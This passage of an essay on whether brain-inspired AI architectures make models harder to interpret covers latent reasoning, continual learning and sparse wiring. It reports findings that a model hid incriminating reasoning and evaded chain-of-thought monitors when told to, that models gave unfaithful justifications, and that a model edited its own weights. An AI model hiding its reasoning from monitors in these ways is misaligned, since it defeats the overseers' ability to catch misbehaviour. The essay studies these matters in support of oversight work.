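However, even a legible chain of thought may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. In one study that Hao and colleagues cite, Miles Turpin and others gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. In another, models improved on some problems by writing rows of dots before answering. The dots meant nothing, but each one gave the model another set of activations to compute with.

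The wording check includes editing the reasoning because of studies like these, but they don't show that written reasoning is worthless. A model can give a misleading reason for a multiple-choice answer it could have reached in one pass, but doing so is much harder when the answer depends on results it had to write down.

### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to avoid detection, it succeeded in some tests. The model's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

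OpenAI also gave reasons to be less worried. The results came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It told reporters that Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That figure is less encouraging if the flags depended on reading the model's chain of thought, because a less effective monitor would also miss more misbehaviour.

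The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that tested whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about the wording of their reasoning, such as to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time when its chains of thought were long.

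Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, in an approach resembling Huginn's. Greenblatt said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

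Nobody has shown that brain-like loops made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol, and the two differ in many ways, including their training data and how OpenAI graded their behaviour during training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to the models' greater intelligence. The study in The Decoder offers some support for this, since larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning than smaller ones.

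The evidence also doesn't show that the loops are harmless. Pachocki and Korbak both worked for OpenAI, which built the model and hasn't published a comparison that would settle the question. The original report also relied on one unnamed person for its technical claims, as flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* points out. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treats the change of architecture as a fact and says it may make the models' reasoning less transparent. It adds that Korbak was one of three OpenAI researchers who had raised concerns about models becoming newly able to hide their thinking.

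OpenAI could test whether loops make reasoning harder to read by training two smaller models on the same data and in the same way, one with loops and one without, and comparing how readable their reasoning is. If the number of loops in Astra is adjustable, OpenAI could also run the same tests on it at several settings. Even if loops did turn out to be responsible, the result would be about the depth of computation between words, and a very deep model without loops might have the same problem. The reported reason for using loops in Astra was efficiency rather than likeness to the brain.

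### Reading reasoning that is not in words

Latent reasoning would be less of a concern if researchers could translate it into words. The easiest approach is to apply the model's usual output step to an internal state and see which words it rates most likely. When Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut's first continuous thought on a maths problem, the words often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation. This is encouraging, but without a success rate we can't judge how reliable the method is.

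Hao and colleagues also interrupted the model after one or two continuous thoughts and made it write the rest of its reasoning. In one ProsQA puzzle, there were four possible first steps from the starting point, "Alex". After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step, "grimpus", and not from "lempus". They concluded that the model had kept several paths open and then narrowed them down, whereas a model that writes its reasoning would have had to commit to one.

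If this is right, the model's reasoning is harder to interpret, because a single state may hold several partial lines of reasoning at once. But the method shows what the model would write if someone stopped it, which may differ from what it would have done next. The version with filler tokens also casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' view that this search explains Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA, because that version scored 96.6% with no way to pass the result of one step back to the first layer for the next.

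Huginn's states are harder to translate. Geiping and colleagues tracked them over repeated loops and plotted their main directions of movement. Most tokens' states settled at a fixed point. Others circled, including the state for "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. The state for "wrong" in another question kept drifting in one direction. The researchers suggest that circling may help with arithmetic and that drifting may count the loops. The patterns recurred when the model started from different random states, so they are not just noise. But the researchers looked at only a few examples. The prediction check would also require altering the patterns to see whether the answers change, which they didn't do.

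*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes up that causal question. It studies versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2 and on two newer models, the larger of which has about 4 billion weights. CODI may be easier to read than Coconut, because its training ties certain internal states to those of a model that writes its steps. Investigators can compare those states with the written steps, whereas Coconut's training discards the text.

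Progress is easier to measure on puzzles with one correct solution, because researchers can turn each intermediate state into a partly completed grid and count the mistakes. This is partly why a puzzle-solving network is a good case for applying the five checks.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, is a small network of 27 million weights that its designers describe as brain-inspired. They argue that the brain relies heavily on hierarchies whose levels work at different speeds, and they built two modules to imitate this. The low-level module, $f_L$, updates its state $z_L$ at every step. The high-level module, $f_H$, updates its state $z_H$ only once every $T$ steps:

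$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \;\text{ at every step}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \;\text{ every } T \text{ steps}$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle. The slow module is meant to do the planning and the fast one the detailed work. Both run inside an outer loop. After each round, the network produces a complete answer, then either stops or carries both modules' states into another round to improve it.

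HRM learned from about 1,000 examples per task and did well on three kinds of puzzle that were hard for language models: difficult Sudokus, mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, and ARC-AGI. Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. HRM's reported score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, was 41%.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, checked this claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a reader's summary, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on hidden tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small model.

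ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of HRM one at a time to find out which were responsible for its score. When it replaced the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. The outer loop mattered much more, particularly during training, though HRM's designers had said relatively little about it. Most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the specific tasks in the evaluation, and training on other tasks helped only a little.

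The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) also supports this conclusion. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights that repeatedly improves its answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, above HRM and most large language models of the time. The loop may not account for all of TRM's performance either. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) highlight a voting procedure in which the model answers many altered copies of a puzzle and the most common answer is chosen.

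*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines HRM's published weights for Sudoku and mazes. It also compares five architectures over 16 rounds. HRM and two simpler looped transformers made fewer mistakes with each round. A plain transformer and an older kind of network did not improve and still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end. This fits ARC Prize's finding, since networks without HRM's hierarchy showed the same gradual improvement.

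HRM gets mixed results on the five checks. It passes the access check easily, because its weights are public and it runs on ordinary computers. It also does well on durability for Sudoku and mazes, where the weights stay frozen, so an explanation should last. On ARC-AGI, its reliance on memorised solutions suggests that users would have to retrain it for new tasks, and an earlier explanation might no longer apply.

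HRM's size is harder to judge. It has 27 million weights, far fewer than a language model, and the puzzles probably don't require them all, since TRM scores better with about a quarter as many. But the size check counts the parts behind a particular behaviour, and a part that runs in 16 rounds may do something different in each. HRM looks much simpler if investigators count such a part once than if they count it 16 times. They need to use the same rule for every design they compare, or a looped network will seem simple only because it reuses its weights.

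HRM fails the wording check because it writes no reasoning. In practice this matters less than it would for a language model. After each round, HRM's answer is a grid anyone can read, such as a half-finished Sudoku, so a person can watch the solution improve even without knowing why a particular cell changed. A general-purpose system that reasoned about a business plan without writing anything down would have no comparable intermediate answer to read.

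For the prediction check, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see what changes. It patches only Sudoku and maze runs, because the ARC-AGI tasks are so varied that the results would be hard to interpret. ARC Prize's experiment also counts as a prediction test, in this case of the designers' own explanation. If HRM succeeded because of its two-speed hierarchy, replacing the hierarchy should have lowered the score substantially, but the score did not fall by much.

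Anyone assessing a design that its makers call brain-like can ask them to run the same experiment. They would replace the brain-like part with an ordinary one of the same size, keep the data and the amount of computation the same, and test both versions on tasks that neither has seen. If the scores are close, the brain-like part isn't what makes the model perform well, and any loss of readability that comes with it brings no benefit. HRM is small enough that outsiders ran this experiment within months of its publication. For a model the size of Astra, only the developer could afford to run it, and would probably have to use smaller versions.

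## Systems that keep learning while in use

The weights of Huginn and HRM stay fixed after training, however many loops the models run, whereas a brain's connections keep changing throughout life. A design that copied this constant change would have the most trouble with the durability check, because an explanation that was correct when investigators wrote it could be wrong a week later.

### Notes, and weights that change

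A language model with frozen weights can still use new information. It can draw on anything earlier in the conversation, and developers can let it save notes and read them again later. Suppose a shop's assistant saves the note "this customer prefers refunds to vouchers" and offers a refund the following week. Its behaviour has changed, but an investigator can open the file, see why, and delete the line. An explanation of the network itself still holds, because the weights have not changed. If the shop had trained the model on the conversation instead, the preference would exist only as small changes to many weights, and the investigator would have no line to read or delete.

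*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. A model can use the text in front of it and what it learned before training ended, but nothing in the text changes its long-term weights. The Google researchers want to remove this limitation, though it makes a model easier to explain.

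### Titans: a memory that learns from surprise

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a language model with a part that learns during use. The part is a small network, $M$, that serves as a long-term memory. For each token, the model calculates a key, $k_t$ (what to look the information up by), and a value, $v_t$ (what to store). The memory should return the value when it receives the key, so its error is

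$$\ell(M; x_t) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

After each token, the memory's weights change as follows, where $g_t$ is the slope of this error:

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha) M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta S_{t-1} - \theta g_t$$

The model calculates new values of $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\theta$ for each token. The slope is large when the memory's answer is badly wrong. The researchers call this slope "surprise", because people better remember events that violate their expectations. The term $\eta S_{t-1}$ carries some of the surprise to the next tokens, so the memory also records what follows a surprising event. The number $\alpha$ is the share of the old memory that fades at each step.

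Suppose a memory has a single weight, $m$, which starts at 0, and the key and value are both 1. The error is $(m - 1)^2$ and its slope is $2(m - 1)$, which is −2 at the start. With $\theta$ at 0.25 and no carry-over or fading, $m$ rises to 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the slope is only −1 and $m$ rises to 0.75. Information therefore changes the memory less as it becomes more familiar.

The rest of the model doesn't learn this way. Attention over a limited stretch of recent text acts as short-term memory, and the weights that hold general knowledge of the task stay fixed. The models were small, with at most 760 million weights, though the researchers report that these models could handle texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce, because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

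How much a memory like this harms durability depends on when it resets. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a related design, notes that learning and skills typically don't persist once the memory is cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". If the memory resets for every new document, each run starts from the same weights, and investigators can explain the fixed parts once. But the memory could change a lot during a run of two million tokens, so investigators should test their explanation near the end of long runs as well as at the start.

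### Nested Learning: parts that change at different speeds

The brain doesn't divide neatly into parts that learn and parts that don't. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues point to its rhythms, which include slow waves linked to storing memories, fast ones linked to the senses, and a range in between. They describe the transformer as having only two extremes, an attention step that adapts to every token and small ordinary networks in its layers that never change after training.

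Their design, HOPE, fills in the middle with a series of memory blocks that update at different intervals. Suppose one block updates every hundred tokens and another every million. The fast block soon overwrites what it learned, but the slow block may still hold some of it, so the model can partly recover what it has forgotten. This might also help investigators, because an explanation of a slow block should stay accurate for longer, so they could re-examine slow blocks less often than fast ones.

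HOPE also has a component that learns to change its own learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts this component to image models, describes the component as five linked memories. They store content, produce the keys and values, and control how fast the component learns and how much it retains, so the content and the learning rule change together. This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's fallback of understanding how a network learns even if nobody can summarise what it has learned. The programmers would still know the code they wrote, but the learning rule at any moment would depend on what the system had already processed. Unrestricted self-modification made the vision models unstable, so the researchers had to limit the size of each step.

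A designer who wants a system to learn after release therefore has several options, and they differ greatly in durability:

| | Frozen model with notes | Memory that resets | Lasting changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new knowledge goes | Into text | Into the weights of the memory | Into any weights that learning can reach |
| Can people read it directly? | Yes | No | No |
| How to remove it | Delete the note | Clear the memory | Restore an earlier copy |
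| What an old explanation still covers | The whole network | Everything outside the memory | Whatever learning has left alone |

### Continual learning in deployed systems

By late 2026, the clearest commercial uses of continual learning were narrow and industrial. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces continual learning for machine-vision software, which lets an inspection system adapt as a production line changes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the old ones, and the continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Durability matters less for these models than it would for a general-purpose system, because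 engineers can keep checking them against the faults that actually occur.

Language models that keep learning while in use were still mostly at the research stage. In December 2025, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues described language models as "largely static" after deployment. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that writes practice articles and questions about new events and trains an existing model on them. In tests on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to about 74%, compared with 63% for one of the best alternatives. The researchers haven't tested it as a system that updates itself continuously from real news.

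The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and let it edit them with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody had independently replicated the result, and the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

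None of these is a general-purpose model that keeps learning permanently from its users, and no leading developer appears to have released one as of late 2026. So the evidence on how long explanations of such a model would stay accurate is indirect.

### Byrnes's picture of brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes has thought more than most about general-purpose systems of this kind. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of his series on them, he defines brain-like AGI as code that uses algorithmic ingredients similar to those behind human intelligence. Researchers could copy these ingredients from the brain or reinvent them, and the code wouldn't need neural spikes or other fine biological details.

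Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *Two subsystems*, the third post. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He thinks it "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and improve only through experience, like those of a network with random starting weights. The much smaller Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. It runs reflexes and sends signals, including rewards, to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel and a person may have roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while the person's rewards social status.

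Scientists haven't settled whether this is right. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, by a researcher who had earlier proposed something similar, calls it "a remarkable synthesis". Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. The dispute matters less for the question of opacity. Whether or not the cortex works that way, people would struggle to read the AI's knowledge because the AI had learned it without labels. Language models also learn from random starting weights.

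Programmers would write the steering part of this kind of AGI, so they could read it, but connecting it to the rest would be difficult. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post, Byrnes imagines a programmer who wants the system to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. The programmer can't simply write code that refers to that idea, because nobody knows in advance where the system will store it, and early in training the system may not have the idea at all.

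### Building a mind without understanding what it learns

Byrnes thinks people could build such a system without understanding what it learns, or even how most of the brain's circuits work. His best example, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. According to a book he quotes, decades of research have not fully explained how the cluster works. But the cluster's function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code.

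He applies the same reasoning to the cortex. He argues that if a circuit does something useful, people should be able to work out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same. He also expects the cortex's learning rules to be fairly simple, because people can learn things that evolution never prepared them for, such as quantum mechanics. Only very general principles could make this possible, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. The complexity would come later, as the cortex used these rules to learn the details of the world.

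Developers already build language models this way. It is much less certain that anyone can find the cortex's learning rules without the biological detail. Byrnes thinks researchers already vaguely understand these rules, but he calls this view a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may have no tidy explanation and may have survived because it helped in 500 situations and hurt in 499.

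### Testing Byrnes's four doubts

In January 2026 Byrnes revised the second post to say why he wouldn't rely on interpretability to make a brain-like AGI safe. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he had met a number of people who thought interpretability would solve the problem by itself. He supports the research as one part of a plan. His four doubts are about knowledge that is hard to explain, the number of entries, constant change and the drawbacks of pausing.

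The first doubt applies equally to systems that aren't brain-like, since a language model trained on sales conversations could also pick up a salesperson's unspoken habits. The doubt is also less serious than it sounds, because investigators may not need to put a habit into words if they can predict when it will operate and what will happen when they switch it off. A manager can know that a salesperson will push the expensive product without knowing exactly how the pitch works.

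The doubt about scale is easy to put into numbers. If a system had ten million entries and a person needed one minute for each, the work would take

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \text{ minutes}}{60 \times 2{,}000 \text{ hours a year}} \approx 83 \text{ working years}$$

Language models have the same problem. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders with up to 262,144 features for one layer of a model with a billion weights. With that many features per layer, a model with 100 layers would have about 26 million features.

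But people no longer have to write the labels. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a Claude model to write explanations of features from the passages that activated them most. If an automated labeller took ten seconds per entry, a developer running a thousand at once could label ten million entries in about 28 hours.

These timings are only illustrations, and the labels could be wrong. If 5% were wrong, the list would contain half a million errors. A person could check a random 1% of the labels in about ten months and get a good estimate of the error rate, but would still not know where most of the errors were. Automation therefore does much more to reduce the labour than to make the labels trustworthy. Labels for single entries also leave out what the entries do in combination, which was Neel Nanda's objection to Cammarata's results.

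### Whether explanations survive further training

A continual learner differs most clearly from a frozen model in that it keeps changing, which raises doubt about whether an explanation of how it works will stay accurate. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, for example to turn it into a chatbot. If a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model still works on the fine-tuned one, at least the list of features still applies.

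Autoencoders trained on a base model often still work after the model is fine-tuned. *Gemma Scope* (2024) applied autoencoders from a base model to its chatbot version. Replacing the chatbot's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions harmed its predictions little, and only slightly more than using autoencoders trained on the chatbot itself. The base model's autoencoders were noticeably worse at reproducing the exact activations. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing features and adds some new ones for chatting, which matter less for predicting the next token. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found much the same in a diffusion language model, a kind that fills in masked text. The original autoencoders worked nearly as well as new ones in every layer tested except the deepest.

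Features can also survive pruning, a much cruder change. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of a small model. When the researchers chose the weights carefully, the share of the variation in the model's activations that the old autoencoder failed to capture rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. When they simply removed the smallest weights, it rose to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A model learns nothing new from pruning, so this is weaker evidence about learning, but it suggests that how the weights change matters as well as how many.

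These results are encouraging but have two limits. An autoencoder can still reconstruct the activations after the model has started using a feature for something else, so explanations of the model's behaviour may no longer be correct even if the list of features still is. Each study also looked at only one round of changes, while a continual learner would go through many. If each round made 2% of the explanations wrong, independently of the other rounds, the share still correct after $n$ rounds would be $0.98^n$, or 36% after 50 rounds and 13% after 100.

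Investigators could avoid starting again each time by studying only what had changed. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which describes the model before and after training with a single list of features:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{before}} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{before}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{after}} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{after}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $d_j^{\text{before}}$ and $d_j^{\text{after}}$ are the directions that represent it in the model before and after training. If $d_j^{\text{before}}$ is close to zero and $d_j^{\text{after}}$ isn't, training probably added the feature. The reverse suggests that training removed it. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses this method to look for side effects of fine-tuning, and finds signs that training gradually suppressed or removed some of the original features.

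The method has improved. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested it on ten models that researchers had trained to show an unusual behaviour. A test counted as a success only if the method found a relevant feature and changing that feature's strength had the expected effect. The new version succeeded on all ten models, and the older versions on six at most. However, such training may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow task leaves clear traces. Months of varied experience might leave many small traces instead, and nobody would know beforehand what to look for.

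### Inspection without a pause

Comparing versions also partly resolves the doubt about pausing, because a developer can copy a system that runs on digital hardware and study the copy while the original keeps running. The explanation will always be a little out of date. If the comparison takes a day, the system can act for a day on things it has learned that nobody has examined, so a cautious developer might still need to limit what it could do in the meantime. This approach would not work for a device whose weights exist only in its own hardware, because nobody could copy them.

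Competition also puts pressure on developers of ordinary models, since checking a frozen model before release takes time, but they have to do it only once per release. Byrnes imagines a careless firm running 100,000 AGIs at full speed. If these were copies of a frozen model, one explanation of the network would cover them all. If each copy kept learning separately, there would soon be 100,000 different systems to explain, unless the firm regularly merged or reset them.

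A brain-like AGI would still have these four problems if it were easier to read than a language model, which is why Byrnes called the comparison a red herring. But being easier to read could make the problems manageable. Suppose that 1% of ten million entries changed each day and a person had to check every change. This would take about 208 people working eight-hour days at one minute per change, and more than 2,000 at ten minutes. A developer could avoid most of this work by freezing the weights between releases and letting the system keep notes, but Byrnes expects AGI to need the kind of learning that frozen weights would prevent.

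## Sparse, local and modular wiring

Feedback loops and lifelong learning can make a system harder to explain, but wiring like the brain's may make it easier. A human neuron connects to only a few thousand of the brain's tens of billions of neurons. Long connections take up space, and every spike uses energy. Engineers can impose similar limits on an artificial network during training, and several groups report that its units and circuits then become easier to interpret. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that copying the brain always makes a system harder to understand.

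### Why units mix variables

Superposition is only one reason why a unit may respond to several variables. Another is that many layers can rotate their internal axes without changing the network's output. Let $z$ be the activations of a layer, and let the next step calculate $y = Wz$. If $R$ is a rotation and $R^T$ is the reverse rotation, then

$$y = Wz = (WR^T)(Rz)$$

because the two rotations cancel. Suppose one unit stands for an object's position, $p$, and another for its brightness, $b$. After a rotation of about 37 degrees, the units hold $0.8p - 0.6b$ and $0.6p + 0.8b$. Each unit now responds to both variables, yet with the adjusted weights the network gives exactly the same answers. Every other angle gives another equally good version, and very few of these versions have one variable per unit.

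Penalizing the network's energy use doesn't solve this by itself. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared activations, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so something else has to make the mixed versions worse.

### How non-negative activity and an energy cost separate them

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that this limit and an energy cost can together push units towards single variables. Their training minimises

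$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \beta_1 \sum_i \max(-a_i, 0) + \beta_2 \sum_i a_i^2 + \beta_3 \sum_j w_j^2$$

where the $a$'s are activations, the $w$'s are weights and the $\beta$'s set the size of each charge. The first term is the network's ordinary error. The others charge for negative activity, for activity in general and for large weights. The last charge is necessary because the network could otherwise shrink all its activations and make up for it with bigger weights.

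The position and brightness example shows why this works. If both variables range evenly and independently from −1 to 1, an unmixed code has to add 1 to each unit to keep it from going negative, so the units hold $p + 1$ and $b + 1$. The average squared activity of each is $\tfrac{1}{3} + 1^2$, or about 1.33, which makes 2.67 for the pair. In the mixed code, $0.8p - 0.6b$ can fall as low as −1.4, as can the other unit, so the network has to add 1.4 to each. The average squared activity of each is then $\tfrac{1}{3} + 1.4^2$, or about 2.29, which makes 4.59 for the pair. The mixed code therefore uses 72% more energy to carry the same information.

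Whittington and colleagues proved a general version of this for codes in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of independent variables plus a constant. If the total variation in the units' activity is fixed, the non-negative codes that use the least energy never mix two variables in one unit.

They then trained networks on data in which six independent variables had been scrambled together. With all the constraints in place, the networks developed a separate subnetwork for each variable. When the researchers removed any one constraint, the units became mixed again. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity didn't separate the variables.

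Separation like this should help with the size check. Suppose a network has 60 hidden units and each of the six variables has its own subnetwork of 10. Explaining an answer that depends on one variable would then take 10 units, rather than the up to 60 it would take if every unit mixed the variables.

The effect also appeared in less artificial settings. On a standard set of computer-generated images that vary in six ways, the constrained networks separated the variables about as well as methods designed to do so, and often better. In deep networks with distorted inputs, the variables stayed mixed in the early layers and separated in the later ones, probably because the early layers had to combine variables to undo the distortion.

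Another experiment simulated a rat finding its way around a space with objects in it. When the objects moved between trials, the model developed two groups of units. One resembled grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern across a space, and the other resembled object-vector cells, which fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object. Without the limit on negative activity, the model had only one group, with irregular patterns. When the objects never moved, the grid patterns became distorted around them, as they do in some experiments on animals.

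### Where the theory stops

A later correction to the paper narrowed the mathematical result. The original included a second theorem, about networks that have to recover the variables from scrambled data. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in its proof, and the theorem is false unless each unit is a linear function of the variables.

The corrected paper gives a counterexample. A network can divide a signal between two units instead of adding a constant to keep it above zero. If $u = (p + b)/\sqrt{2}$, one unit holds $\max(u, 0)$ and the other holds $\max(-u, 0)$. Another pair does the same for $(p - b)/\sqrt{2}$. All four units mix position and brightness, yet they use half the energy of the best linear code whose output weights have the same total size. An unmixed code with paired units would use the same energy as this one, because rotation doesn't change $p^2 + b^2$, so the energy penalty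 doesn't favor the more readable code.

Many ordinary artificial units replace negative values with zero, so they could easily form such pairs. Whittington and colleagues' nonlinear networks did separate the variables, but the evidence for networks of this kind is experimental and does not guarantee that they will always do so.

For units to separate, the variables also have to vary freely enough. A mixed unit that holds $0.8p - 0.6b$ needs the full 1.4 only if the lowest position and the highest brightness sometimes occur together. If they never do, it needs less. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that the variables' ranges matter more than whether they are statistically independent. Units separate when the variables can reach their extremes in every combination. Much of what a general-purpose system learns about doesn't occur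 in every combination. For example, snow and sunbathing rarely occur together. Some mixed units would therefore probably remain even in a network with all these constraints.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, build a broader argument on this work. They think that a few biological details, chiefly non-negative firing and tight limits on energy and space, are mostly responsible for making single neurons meaningful. They suspect that spikes, dendrites and ion channels usually have less effect on which procedure the brain uses. If they are right, a designer could copy the features that help investigators and leave out many of those that make real neurons complicated.

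They also argue that single units can reveal which procedure a network has learned. Their example is a puzzle with four points. A point belongs to class A if its first two coordinates have the same sign and to class B if they don't. A third coordinate gives the answer away, but only by an amount $\Delta$. A network can solve the puzzle with two units that read the third coordinate, or with four units that each recognise one point. If training charges for the squared weights, the two solutions cost

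$$\frac{4}{\Delta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{8}{\sqrt{2 + \Delta^2}}$$

When $\Delta$ is 0.5, the penalty is 8 for reading the third coordinate and 5.3 for recognising each point. When $\Delta$ is 1, reading the third coordinate has the lower penalty, at 4 compared with 4.6. The two penalties are equal when $\Delta$ is about 0.82. Anyone who looked at what the units respond to could tell which solution the network had found.

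Whittington and Dorrell conclude that the brain may be easier to interpret than people often think, but they admit that this thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their best examples come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They say much more work is needed in areas such as vision, where researchers often don't know exactly what problem the brain is solving.

### Charging for the length of a connection

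In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark proposed Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which makes long connections expensive. They gave every unit a position in an imaginary space and added a charge to the training error. In simplified form, it is

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of their connection. A weight of 0.5 costs four times as much between units that are four steps apart as between neighbours. Training therefore tends to remove long connections unless they reduce the error by enough to be worth it, and units that work together end up close to each other. A person can often see the resulting modules in a drawing of the network.

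*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) cites this method as a case in which local wiring improved interpretability with only a slight loss of performance, though only on small tasks. The paper points out that the positions are only coordinates assigned to the artificial neurons, whereas a neuron's position in the brain is physical. This helps investigators because the network still does well on the access check, which a device with physically local wiring might not.

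Penalising long connections can also give image models a layout like the brain's. Whittington and Dorrell describe networks that developed realistic maps of the visual system, including pinwheel patterns, in which neurons that prefer different angles of line are arranged around a point. Neighbouring units in such a map respond to similar things, so an investigator who has identified one unit can make a good guess about those nearby. But a neat layout doesn't make the computation simpler, because a network computes the same thing if its units are rearranged and keep their connections. A length penalty reduces the number of parts to explain only if it also removes connections or separates the work into modules.

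### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed test of sparse wiring comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. They wanted to make the models easier to understand, not to imitate the brain, but each unit in these models, like a neuron, connects to only a few others.

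The models were small transformers, similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After each training step, the training procedure kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. It started with a dense model, which has almost no zero weights, and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Only about a quarter of the activations at each point could be active at once.

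To measure the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used nearly the same procedure as the size check to find the smallest circuit that could still do it well. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that were about equally good at predicting code.

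When they ran the test in reverse, removing only the parts in a circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore necessary for these tasks as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer contains one unit that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention step uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines which mark the model uses to close the text. This account covers every step, while circuit tracing on large models leaves some out.

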